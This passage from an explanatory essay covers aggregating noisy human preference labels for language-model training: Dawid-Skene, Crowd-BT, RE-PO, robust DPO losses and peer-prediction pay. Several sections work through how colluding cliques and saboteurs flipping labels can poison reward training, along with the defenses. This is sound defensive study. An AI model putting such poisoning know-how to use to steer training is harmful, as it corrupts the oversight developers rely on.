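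But x_Ana could also be −0.71, because every product stays the same if all three x values change sign. The accuracies are then 0.15, 0.15 and 0.32, and every label inferred to be correct flips. The same ambiguity arises with two opposed groups of annotators, and more labels don't resolve it. The developer has to assume that annotators are better than chance on the whole, which the example did by starting everyone at 0.7. Starting at 0.3 would have led to the reversed solution. Ibrahim and colleagues note that, for the one-coin model, knowing that one particular annotator is right more than half the time is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

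The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. If Ana and Ben both tend to favor the longer response, they will agree more often than their accuracy warrants. The model will overrate both of them and underrate Cleo, who may be the only one reading for content. Annotators may also make the same errors because they had the same training, and a clique can coordinate its labels on purpose. Hard items can cause shared errors too, so some models, such as GLAD, also estimate each item's difficulty.

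Dawid and Skene's algorithm usually beats majority voting on real data. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the two on three datasets with known answers, all labeled by annotators from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. The algorithm cut the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on the first, from 21.3% to 12.0% on the second and from 10.3% to 7.3% on the third. But a method can do far worse than majority voting if the data don't meet its requirements. On the third dataset, where annotators hadn't all labeled every item, a method that requires them to do so got 49% of the items wrong.

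### From labels to scores

Dawid and Skene's model treats each item separately. Comparisons have more structure, because if response A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. A model that assigns a score to every response can use this structure to assess an annotator even on pairs that nobody else labeled.

Xi Chen and colleagues took this step in 2013 with Crowd-BT. It has the same formula as the model in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, q σ(d) + (1 − q) σ(−d), where q is the annotator's reliability and d the gap between the two scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes this as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one with the shared rewards and one with their negatives. It is as if the annotator first tossed a biased coin to decide whether to follow the rewards or their opposite, and then made the comparison. The alternative is the Boltzmann-rational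 model, in which the annotator's competence β multiplies the gap, so that annotator s prefers response w to response l with probability

σ(β_s (r_w − r_l)).

An ideal annotator has a β of 1, a spammer who clicks at random has 0, and an adversary who reverses the rewards has −1.

Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann-rational model describe different kinds of error. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with q = 0.9 picks the better response 68% of the time at a gap of 1 and 89% at a gap of 4, but never more than 90%, however large the gap. In the Boltzmann-rational model, an annotator with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time at a gap of 1, 88% at 4 and 98% at 8. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators whose attention lapses, which can happen on any pair. An annotator who reads carefully half the time and clicks at random otherwise fits it exactly, with q = 0.75. The Boltzmann-rational model suits annotators with poor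 judgment, who often get close calls wrong but can still tell when one response is much worse.

In the second model, doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a β of 1 cannot be interpreted until the developer chooses a convention for the scale of the rewards.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* introduces an EM algorithm for this model, BoRaEM. Its unseen quantities are not the right labels but artificial variables, one per comparison, which turn the logistic formula into a least-squares problem. The algorithm starts every annotator at β = 0.8 and repeats these steps:

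1. For each comparison, calculate κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), where η is the annotator's β times the estimated gap. This is 0.25 when η is zero and shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable.
2. Update each annotator's β to the sum of their gaps (chosen minus rejected) divided by twice the sum of κ × gap².
3. Update the rewards by solving a system of linear equations in which a comparison counts in proportion to β² × κ.

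Steps 2 and 3 alternate several times before the algorithm returns to step 1. Suppose an annotator has labeled four pairs, each with an estimated gap of size 1, and picked the higher-scoring response in three of them. At the starting value of β, κ is about 0.24, and step 2 gives a β of about 1.05. Four labels are weak evidence for a β this high, so the implementation adds a term to the denominator that pulls β towards zero, which reduces it to 0.51. With forty labels in the same proportions, it would be 0.95.

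Estimating annotator reliability makes little difference when no spammers are added to the data. On a dataset of 250,249 comparisons in which annotators judged which of two people looked older, BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, against 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This dataset had already been filtered to remove annotators who failed on easy pairs, so there was little left to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did best with 70.0%, followed by BoRaEM with 69.6% and the ordinary model with 68.0%.

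The researchers then added simulated annotators to the first dataset. One test used annotators who chose at random, another used annotators who always picked the same side of the screen, a third used annotators who reversed their answers, and a fourth mixed all three. As the share of simulated annotators rose from zero to 44.4%, BoRaEM and two earlier models that also estimate each annotator's competence lost the least accuracy. Crowd-BT came next, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model lost much of its accuracy. The simulated annotators never made up a majority, so the tests did not reach the point where the models might settle on the reversed solution.

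In another experiment, the researchers drew β uniformly from −1 to 1, so about half of the simulated annotators were adversaries. BoRaEM and Crowd-BT again did well. But labels from this evenly divided pool fit a ranking and its exact reverse equally well, so the algorithms can't have determined from the labels alone which of the two was correct.

Estimating competence can also reduce accuracy. In simulations without adversaries, the ordinary model was more accurate than BoRaEM when comparisons were few. With 500 annotators and 2,000 comparisons, each annotator supplies only four labels, and errors in the estimates of β outweigh the benefit of using them.

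### The language model as an extra annotator

Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, and the responses are almost all different, so nobody can compare annotators on shared items, and a separate score for every response would rest on a single comparison. A neural network can make up for this lack of overlap because it generalizes across responses. Ibrahim and colleagues show how a trained classifier can replace the fixed prior probabilities of the Dawid-Skene model, so the network's prediction for an item counts as evidence alongside the annotators' labels.

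Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply this idea to language models. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it has become under the model in training than under a frozen copy, and uses the gap between two scores as in Bradley-Terry. At any point in training, the language model thus implies a probability p that the response the annotator chose really is the better one. If the annotator's reliability is η, the expectation step gives the probability that the label is right as

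w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The log-odds of w are ln(η/(1 − η)) + ln(p/(1 − p)), so the language model acts as an additional annotator whose weight depends on its confidence. When η = 0.9 and the model's output is uninformative (p = 0.5), w is 0.9. It falls to 0.69 at p = 0.2 and to 0.32 at p = 0.05, where the method treats the label as more likely wrong than right.

Training uses w as a soft label, with the loss

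−w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p).

This loss is smallest when p equals w, so a label pulls the model towards the annotator's choice if w is above p. This is the case whenever η is above 0.5. With a p of 0.05 and a w of 0.32, the pull is less than a third as strong as it would be if the label were fully trusted. The annotator's new reliability is the average w of all their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues update it after each small batch, keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the batch average. For example, if an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and their three labels in a batch have w values of 0.9, 0.69 and 0.32, their reliability drops to about 0.87.

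Some of the labels that the method rejects are plainly bad. In one case, the prompt asked only for a category number. The chosen response gave the number followed by a long, rambling series of invented problems, while the other gave the number and a sentence of explanation. The method assigned this label a 3.7% chance of being right.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using four training methods. Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, which measures a model's win rate, or how often a language model judges its answers better than those of a reference model. The largest gains were 7.0 points. With DPO, Mistral's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. With IPO, a related method, Llama's unadjusted win rate rose from 41.6% to 48.6%. Most other gains were smaller, and in a few cases label smoothing, which makes every label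 a little less certain, did better than RE-PO.

The datasets didn't record who had labeled what, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of a single annotator with a single η. These gains must therefore come from discounting labels that were improbable under the language model, not from telling good annotators from bad ones. The size of the gains also depended on η's starting value. Mistral reached 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, which cut its gain over ordinary DPO from seven points to two or three.

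MultiPref is a better test because it identifies its 227 annotators, so each can have their own η. On this dataset, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most annotators ended up with a reliability close to 1 and a minority with a much lower one, whatever the starting value. But Cao and colleagues compared this version only with ordinary DPO, not with a version that gives all 227 annotators the same η, so it is hard to know how much the individual estimates contributed.

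### Estimating reliability before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from the labels before training starts, without using the language model. It runs the Dawid-Skene algorithm with three possible labels (response 1, response 2 or a tie) and a full confusion matrix for each annotator. An annotator's reliability is the probability of reporting the right label, averaged over the three possible true labels. The algorithm picks the most probable label for each pair of responses, and the developer drops the pairs it labels as ties.

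A second step gives each remaining pair a weight in training. Huang and colleagues calculate each response's share of the votes, counting reliable annotators more and ignoring votes for a tie. They then subtract the entropy of this split from 1 to get a consistency score s, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1), so a unanimous pair gets 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5. This weighting is fairly mild, and the first step affects disputed pairs more. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% when all annotators counted equally to 29% under the Dawid-Skene estimate.

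With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. It was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the consistency weights, so most of the gain came from inferring the labels and dropping ties. On Arena-Hard, Llama improved from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Huang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, which lists the labels for each pair without identifying the annotators, so they treated all labels at the same list position as one person's. The method still improved most results, but each reliability it estimated on this dataset is for a list position, which may combine labels from several people.

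Huang and colleagues found an average reliability of only 0.65 on MultiPref, although Cao and colleagues had found most of the same 227 annotators close to 1. Huang and colleagues used only the helpfulness ratings, counted ties as a possible right answer, and compared annotators with each other, whereas Cao and colleagues compared each annotator with a language model that was learning from the annotators' labels. An annotator's estimated reliability therefore depends on the method as well as the person. It also depends on how much the annotator has labeled, as Huang and colleagues traced most of the scores below 0.4 to annotators with very few labels.

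### When the model in training is the judge

RE-PO uses the language model to judge annotators, and their labels in turn change the model. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. Such a model would also resolve the ambiguity between a set of labels and its reverse, because its probabilities would identify the better response, but a developer who already had one would hardly need the annotators.

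A biased model can lead to wrong estimates of annotators' reliability. Suppose a language model favors long answers, and an annotator consistently and rightly prefers short ones. If the model assigns each of the annotator's choices a probability of 0.2, and this probability stays fixed, three full updates lower the annotator's estimated reliability from 0.9 to 0.69, 0.36 and then 0.12. Because the last value is below 0.2, the annotator's labels now push the model towards longer answers.

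In actual training the model changes, and at first it moves toward the annotator's preference, because a w of 0.69 is well above 0.2. The outcome depends on whether the model learns from the annotator's labels before it discounts them, and on what the other annotators prefer. If most of them share the model's preference for long answers, the model will probably end up discounting this annotator's labels. This is one way an honest minority can come to look unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust wrong labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, which all began with models already trained to follow instructions.

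A large model trained for long enough can also fail in the opposite way, by memorizing its data, including the bad labels. It then gives nearly every label a high probability, so every w approaches 1 and all annotators look reliable. This may partly explain why so many MultiPref annotators scored close to 1.

Cao and colleagues tested their reliability estimates by taking the labels of another language model, GPT-4o, as the truth and corrupting copies of the data by set amounts. The estimates closely followed the real reliabilities. But the researchers added the errors at random, and a model can learn the right preferences despite random errors. A bias that the model shares with many annotators would be much harder to detect. Results on AlpacaEval 2 can't rule out such a bias, because the judge is a language model and may share it. On MultiPref, the gains were similar with a different language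 model as judge, but no people took part in the evaluation.

Using the learner's own policy to estimate annotator reliability is safer when the learner has another source of information. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) trains programs to play simple games and to control blood sugar in simulated patients. Several simulated annotators mark the program's actions as right or wrong, and the method estimates their reliability during training, using the program's current policy as the prior over which action is best. The program also receives a reward from the game or the simulated patient, which can correct its policy when it initially disagrees with an annotator who is right. A language model trained only on preferences has no separate reward to correct it in this way.

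Whether the model is a suitable judge also depends on the annotators' role. If they extend the designers' judgment, in Coyne's sense, and the designers have already trained the model to behave roughly as intended, a label the model rates as very unlikely may well be a mistake. If the annotators have authority to decide how the model should behave, their job is to change its current preferences, and a low reliability estimate may only mean that they want to change them a lot.

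## Cliques and saboteurs against label aggregation

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that annotators make errors independently, so it counts agreement produced by copying as evidence of accuracy. A small clique can therefore appear to be the most reliable group in the pool.

### Three colluders against four honest annotators

This example is calculated from the model's formulas and is not a published experiment. Seven annotators label every pair of responses in a large batch, and each response in a pair is equally likely to be the better one. Four annotators are honest, work independently and are right 70% of the time. The other three form a clique and always report one shared label, which is unrelated to the truth.

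The one-coin model can fit these labels in two ways. In the right solution, honest annotators have an accuracy of 0.7 and clique members 0.5. The wrong solution takes the clique's label as the truth, so clique members have an accuracy of 1.0 and honest annotators, who match the clique's label half the time, have 0.5.

Fitting the model selects whichever solution makes the observed labels more probable. Under the wrong solution, the clique's label has a probability of ½, its three members report that label with probability 1, and each of the four honest reports has a probability of ½. The product has five factors of ½, so the log-likelihood per pair is 5 ln ½, or about −3.47.

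Under the correct solution, the model treats the clique's reports as three separate guesses, which contribute 3 ln ½, or −2.08. The honest annotators' contribution depends on how they split.

| Split among the four | Probability of one such set of labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | ½ (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.124 | 25% |
| 3 to 1 | ½ (0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.3³ × 0.7) = 0.061 | 49% |
| 2 to 2 | 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.044 | 26% |

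The logarithms of these probabilities average −2.71, which brings the total to −4.79. The wrong solution scores 1.32 higher per pair, so after 100 pairs the labels are about 10⁵⁷ times as probable under it, and the gap grows with more data. A model that treated the clique's three reports as a single guess would score −3.40, higher than both solutions, so the problem is the assumption of independent errors.

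A plain majority vote does better here. It is right on 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for the wrong solution of the Dawid-Skene model. When the clique's label is right, the majority is also right unless all four honest annotators err, so it is right 99% of the time. When the clique's label is wrong, all four honest annotators must be right to outvote it, which happens 24% of the time. The four honest annotators alone would be right on 78% of pairs, with ties settled by a coin toss.

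The EM algorithm finds the wrong solution quickly. If it starts from the majority vote, the clique members agree with the majority on 88% of pairs, while the honest annotators agree with it on 62%. The clique's three votes then have a combined weight of 5.9, against 2.0 for the four honest votes, so the clique determines the label of every pair from then on. Starting from the true accuracies doesn't help, because any small deviation of the clique's estimated accuracy from 0.5 grows by about 65% per round. Assuming that annotators are better than chance on average doesn't help either, because their average accuracy in the wrong solution is 71%.

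In a large pool where everyone labels everything, the wrong solution fits better once there are about 12 clique members for every 100 honest annotators, if the honest annotators are right 70% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, it takes about 53 per 100. In both cases, a majority vote would still be right on nearly every pair. An EM algorithm that starts from the majority vote would be too, but only because it would stop at a solution that isn't the best fit.

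### Spammers and colluders in real datasets

In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) added simulated annotators to four real datasets with known answers. Some were spammers, who labeled at random, and others were colluders, who all gave the same random label, like the clique in the example. The simulated annotators labeled every item, and the researchers kept adding them until they supplied half of all labels.

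The Dawid-Skene model and the related GLAD model withstood the spammers on all four datasets, while majority voting lost accuracy as spammers joined. Colluders sharply reduced the accuracy of all three methods on every dataset. Estimating annotators' reliability thus protects against independent errors but not against shared ones.

Half of the labels can come from far fewer than half of the annotators. One of the datasets had 164 annotators and ten labels per item. If ten colluders joined and labeled every item, they would supply half of the labels but make up only about 6% of the annotators.

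Ueda and colleagues correct for this imbalance by estimating how likely each annotator is to label a given item and dividing the label's weight by that probability. An annotator who labels everything gets a weight of 1, and one who labels one item in twenty gets a weight of 20. This made all three methods more accurate when colluders were present. But a clique whose members label no more than others would keep its full weight, while honest annotators who label a lot would lose some of theirs. Without simulated annotators, the correction helped on the two datasets where busier annotators tended to be less accurate. A developer usually can't tell in advance whether busier annotators are less accurate, because checking requires known answers.

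### Finding a clique in the agreement table

Copying does leave a trace in the agreement rates. As before, write x for 2p − 1, so that with independent errors, twice the agreement rate of two annotators minus 1 equals the product of their x values. An honest annotator in the example has an x of 0.4. The actual table looks like this:

| | With an honest annotator | With a clique member |
|---|---|---|
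| Honest annotator | 0.16 | 0 |
| Clique member | 0 | 1 |

No set of x values can produce this table. The entry of 1 requires the clique members to have an x of 1, and the zeros then require the honest annotators to have an x of 0. But then the honest annotators would agree with each other no more often than chance, which contradicts the entry of 0.16. This wrong solution still has a smaller error than the right one, which misses the entry of 1. A method that can set aside some entries as corrupt might recover the honest annotators' accuracies.

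*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) presents such a method. A table is rank-one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, and "completion" means filling in the entries for annotators who share no items. The method repeatedly updates each annotator's x. Suppose Ana is one of twelve honest annotators in a pool with a clique of three. For each of her eleven honest colleagues, the method calculates a value for Ana's x by dividing the pair's shared entry by the colleague's own x, which gives 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. For each clique member, the same calculation gives 0. The developer sets a number F, here 3, and the method discards up to F values above Ana's current estimate and up to F below it, then averages the rest. It therefore discards the three zeros, and her estimate stays at 0.4.

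Ma and Olshevsky prove exactly when this works, assuming that the agreement rates have no sampling noise and that no annotator shares items with more than F adversaries. The network linking annotators who share items must be (2F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of annotators, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside it. If all annotators share items with each other, adversaries can make up just under a quarter of the pool. That limit allows the clique of three in fifteen but not the clique of three in seven. An earlier method by Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) tolerates nearly half, according to Ma and Olshevsky, but requires nearly all annotators to label nearly all items.

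Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, allow a full confusion matrix for each honest annotator instead of a single accuracy. Their method looks for a group of annotators whose agreement rates have a simple common structure:

1. Calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees, and separate the table into a regular part and a few irregular entries.
2. Try to write each annotator's column as a combination of a few other columns. Honest annotators' columns can be built from each other, because their agreement comes from the correct labels alone.
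3. Divide the annotators into two groups on this basis.
4. Treat the larger group as honest, or the group that contains one annotator the developer already trusts.
5. Combine the other group's labels into a single label per item, and add that to the honest group as if it came from one more annotator.

The last step fixes the problem in the example by giving the clique one vote instead of three, so its members' agreement no longer counts as evidence of accuracy. But the method needs more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels. That means at least five for a choice between two responses and at least ten if ties are allowed, so the four honest annotators in the example are not quite enough.

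If the developer assumes that the larger group is honest, the method tolerates adversaries as long as they make up no more than half of the pool. With one trusted annotator, it can tolerate more, as long as enough honest annotators remain and the grouping is right. Traganitis and Giannakis tested both versions on six real datasets, with simulated adversaries who gave the same wrong answer on 90% of items. Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model lost accuracy with only a few adversaries. Ma and Olshevsky's method beat them until adversaries made up about half of the annotators, and in most cases the new method was more accurate than all three.

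The method had more trouble with adversaries who misreported on only some items and imitated ordinary annotators on the rest. In a synthetic test where 30% of annotators were adversaries of this kind, the method detected none of them when the adversaries corrupted only a small share of items, and placed everybody in one group. A clique that wants to change the model's answers on one subject could behave this way, by labeling everything else honestly. The method also assumes that adversaries can't see the honest annotators' labels.

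An honest minority can look like a clique in the agreement table. Suppose 70 annotators judge responses by accuracy and 30 by tone, and accuracy and tone are unrelated in the batch. The 30 would agree with one another more often than chance predicts, but not with the other 70. The method would probably put them in a separate group, and the last step would then reduce their 30 votes to one. That would be wrong if the annotators had the authority to decide how the model should behave.

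### Assigning items at random

Developers can also limit a clique's influence before labeling starts by assigning each pair to annotators drawn at random from a large pool. A clique's share of the places on each pair is then, on average, its share of the pool. When annotators choose their own items, three colluders can take three of the five places on any pair they care about. The table shows how often a clique would fill at least three of five places under random assignment.

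| Clique's share of the pool | Pairs on which it has a majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% |

There is no sharp limit to the share that random assignment tolerates, but the protection weakens quickly above 10% or 20%.

Ma and Olshevsky suggest drawing a random network of annotators and giving each item to a random pair of linked annotators. Their condition for recovering the honest annotators' accuracies then says roughly how many links each annotator needs in a pool of n:

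links per annotator ≥ ln n + 2F ln(ln n).

In a pool of 1,000 annotators, each annotator needs about 26 links to tolerate five adversaries among those links. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large pools, but it suggests that not every pair of annotators needs to overlap.

Random assignment stops colluders from choosing where to vote together. It does little against a clique that follows a rule, such as always preferring the response that flatters a certain politician, because its members don't need to know who else is labeling a pair. It also does nothing about one person who controls a large share of the accounts.

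### When nobody knows who labeled what

All of these defenses rely on a record of who gave each label, which many preference datasets lack. Without one, a developer can only assume that some share of the labels is corrupt and train the reward model in a way that limits those labels' influence.

An early approach for language models is R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced. It adds a correction δ to the reward gap of every comparison:

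P(chosen over rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ).

A positive δ lets the model explain a surprising label as an error instead of changing the rewards. Training adds a penalty of λ times the size of δ, so that most corrections stay at zero. For given rewards, the best value is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0).

With λ = 0.2, the threshold ln(1/λ − 1) is about 1.39. A label gets no correction if the current rewards favor its preferred response by more than this. Any other label gets just enough correction to raise its reward gap to 1.39, where its pull on the rewards is exactly λ. No label's pull can therefore exceed 0.2, whereas in ordinary training a label that contradicts a gap of 4 has a pull of 0.98.

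Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the rewards vanishes as data accumulate, provided that the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly than the total. Growth from 100 corrupt labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million would fit this condition. The condition would fail if 5% of annotators were saboteurs, because about 5% of labels would be corrupt however many the developer collected. The theorem shows that rare errors do little harm, but it sets the penalty so high that every δ is zero. This makes R3M identical to ordinary training, so the theorem doesn't show that R3M handles those errors better.

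The experiments are better evidence for the method. In three simulated robot tasks, R3M beat ordinary training under three kinds of labeling error, including one in which annotators paid too much attention to the end of a clip. A DPO version of R3M also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization with Llama-2 7B, both on the original data and after the researchers flipped labels at random.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a trimmed likelihood instead. The developer sets ε, the share of labels that may be corrupt, and the method fits the rewards using only the 1 − ε of comparisons that are most likely under those rewards. rDPO (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a known share of labels were flipped at random and corrects for it. If 10% were flipped, an observed split of 70 to 30 implies an original split of 75 to 25.

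*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains for the worst case. For each label, it adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss whenever the implicit reward gap favors the chosen response. The penalty is ρ times the gap, where ρ is the largest probability that the label is wrong. For a single label, ordinary DPO would widen the gap forever. With the penalty, the loss is smallest at a gap of ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) when ρ is below 0.5, which is 2.2 for a ρ of 0.1, and at a gap of zero when ρ is 0.5 or more. The full method also guards against changes in prompts and in the mix of groups.

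The effect of an honest minority differs greatly between these losses. The table applies each loss to 100 labels on one pair, split 70 to 30, assuming the model can fit the pair freely. For TPO, it includes only the penalty on the gap.

| Training loss | Reward gap | Implied preference for response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 70% |
| rDPO, 10% flipped | 1.10 | 75% |
| Trimmed likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 1.25 | 78% |
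| R3M, λ = 0.2 | 2.37 | 91% |
| TPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 63% |

Trimming discards ten of the 30 minority labels because they fit worst. With ε = 0.3 it would discard all 30, and the gap would grow without limit. R3M keeps every label, but it corrects all of the minority's labels and hardly any of the majority's, so the model ends up much more confident than the annotators were. Both methods identify bad labels by how surprising they are, but a minority's labels are surprising too. TPO makes the model more cautious and slightly increases the minority's influence.

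Which loss works best depends on which labels are wrong. Jian and Yang flipped growing shares of the training labels for Llama-3.2-1B and measured accuracy on clean test comparisons. Every method became less accurate as the share rose. With random flips, rDPO did best, as its assumptions would suggest. When the flips targeted the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO, another variant, did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher ones. In a separate test where the simulated preferences changed between training and use, the penalty on the gap alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B only from 82.9% to 83.3%.

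### Limiting the damage from chosen labels

A saboteur who knows how training works can choose which labels to flip, and so may do more damage than random flips would. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, look for a guarantee against any choice of at most K flips. They calculate how much flipping each pair's label could affect training, then remove the K pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify which labels are corrupt.

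In the simple models they analyze, this effect depends only on how much the features of the two responses differ, not on which response the annotator chose. Changing labels therefore doesn't let a saboteur influence which pairs the method removes. The method also can't single out an honest minority, because removing a pair removes everyone's labels on it. But pairs of very different responses are often the most informative, and the method removes them even if all their labels are correct.

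The guarantee limits how far the direction of training can deviate from what it would have been on the full, clean data. The limit is the sum of two terms, one for the information lost with the removed pairs and one for any flips among the remaining pairs. The second term is at most

K / (N − K) × (the largest effect among the remaining pairs),

where N is the number of pairs. If the developer sets K too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If K is too high, the developer loses clean data for nothing. A softer version keeps the high-impact pairs but reduces their weight.

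Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 48,000 of them (30%), which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured the damage by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model trained on clean data and one trained on the flipped data, which is zero if the two behave identically.

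When the attack flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, so a response drawn from the clean model was typically about 17% more probable under that model than under the damaged one. Removing the high-impact pairs reduced the divergence to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. But this case is the most favorable to the defense, because the defense removes the same pairs that the attack corrupted.

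The gains were much smaller against flips chosen to push the model towards a particular target. Here the researchers also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point. The divergence was 0.130 with this penalty alone, and removing high-impact pairs reduced it only to 0.118. On three datasets, the defense outperformed ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were corrupt. At lower rates it could do more harm than the flips, so a developer who expects 2% of labels to be bad may be better off without it. The guarantee covers only models whose preferences are linear in fixed features, although the researchers ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear models.

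These methods assume that the saboteur chooses which labels to flip before training begins. But many developers collect feedback while the model is in use, so a saboteur can watch it change and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit, called a certificate, on the damage from an adversary who sees the model after every update and supplies a fixed share of the data. The limit holds for every strategy the adversary might use.

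Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for adversaries who supplied 1% to 5% of the data in image classification tasks. In every case, the damage from the attacks they tried stayed below the certificate. They also applied the method to a simple reward model trained on helpfulness and correctness ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. The models' vulnerability depended heavily on the learning rate and on how strongly training penalized large weights. A developer can therefore use the certificates to choose safer settings before collecting any feedback. So far the method works only for linear models on top of fixed features, and they leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future research.

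## Paying annotators by comparison with their peers

Robust training limits the harm from bad labels, but a developer can also pay annotators for careful and honest work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that, without monitoring, annotators will drift towards labeling at random to save effort.

One option is to slip in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and promised a bonus to those who got all such questions right. But developers don't have known answers for most comparisons. Peer prediction instead pays annotators using formulas that compare their reports with other people's.

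### Paying for agreement

Under the simplest formula, Ana earns a dollar if her label matches Ben's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why this fails. Their example is about product reviews, but it applies equally well to annotators who mark single responses as acceptable or unacceptable. In it, half the responses are good and half are poor. An annotator accepts a good response 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time, so the overall acceptance rate is 65%.

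Ana reads a response and finds it unacceptable. Given her judgment, the response has only a 21% chance of being good, but Ben would still accept it with a probability of 53.6%. Ana therefore earns the dollar for agreeing with him 46.4% of the time if she reports her judgment and 53.6% of the time if she reports "acceptable". Paying for agreement rewards her for reporting the answer Ben is more likely to give, so the developer never learns that she found the response unacceptable.

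Comparisons have a similar problem. Shuffling the order of the two responses makes left and right equally likely to win, but an annotator who prefers a short answer and knows that most people prefer long ones still earns more by picking the long one.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's solution is to pay Ana for how well her report predicts Ben's, which takes three steps:

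1. Ana reports her judgment.
2. The developer uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely Ben is to accept the same response, given Ana's report.
3. When Ben has reported, the developer scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule and pays Ana accordingly.

In the example, the forecast is 71.2% if Ana reports "acceptable" and 53.6% if she reports "unacceptable". If she finds the response unacceptable, her logarithmic score averages −0.69 for saying so and −0.76 for lying. She scores higher by being honest, even though she will probably disagree with Ben, because lying commits her to an overconfident forecast.

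If Ben is honest, the forecast the developer derives from Ana's honest report is exactly what she should believe about Ben's report. Under a proper scoring rule, any other forecast earns her less on average, so honesty is an equilibrium. The proof requires only that different judgments lead to different forecasts, and Miller and colleagues show that they do except by coincidence. Ana doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the developer's calculations.

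The developer can multiply the scores by any positive rate and add any constant without changing the incentive to be honest, but the rate must be high enough to make reading worthwhile. In the example, an annotator who doesn't read does best by always reporting "acceptable", which scores −0.656 on average, while an honest reader scores −0.632. If reading a response takes effort worth 10 cents to an annotator, the developer must pay at least $4.15 per point. At that rate, an annotator who reports "acceptable" earns $3.74 more if Ben agrees than if he doesn't, so luck affects pay for any single label far more than effort does. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator against several peers and paying the average, which reduces this variation.

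A higher rate can also outweigh an annotator's interest in a particular result. If getting an unacceptable response accepted is worth $1 to Ana, a rate of about $14.50 per point is enough to keep her honest. But the developer has to guess how much the result is worth to her, and has to pay everyone that rate if they can't tell who has such an interest.

With at least three annotators, the developer can also make the payments sum to zero by charging each annotator the score of a colleague whose score they can't affect. Less accurate annotators then lose money on average to more accurate ones, so they may not want to take part.

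### What the developer must know in advance

To calculate the forecasts, the developer needs to know what share of responses are good and how often annotators accept good and poor ones. The annotators must also share these beliefs. Suppose that 80% of the responses in a new batch are good, and the annotators know this, but the developer still assumes 50%. When Ana finds a response unacceptable, she expects a 65.9% chance that Ben will accept it. Under the developer's outdated forecasts, reporting "acceptable" pays more whenever this chance is above 62.6%. Ana should therefore report "acceptable" whatever she thinks of the response, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

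Past ratings can supply the missing numbers. Miller and colleagues suggest grouping products by the share of good ratings they received, for example into nine groups from 10% to 90%, and counting the products in each group. For preference data, this requires earlier batches in which several annotators labeled each item, and a new batch that resembles the earlier ones.

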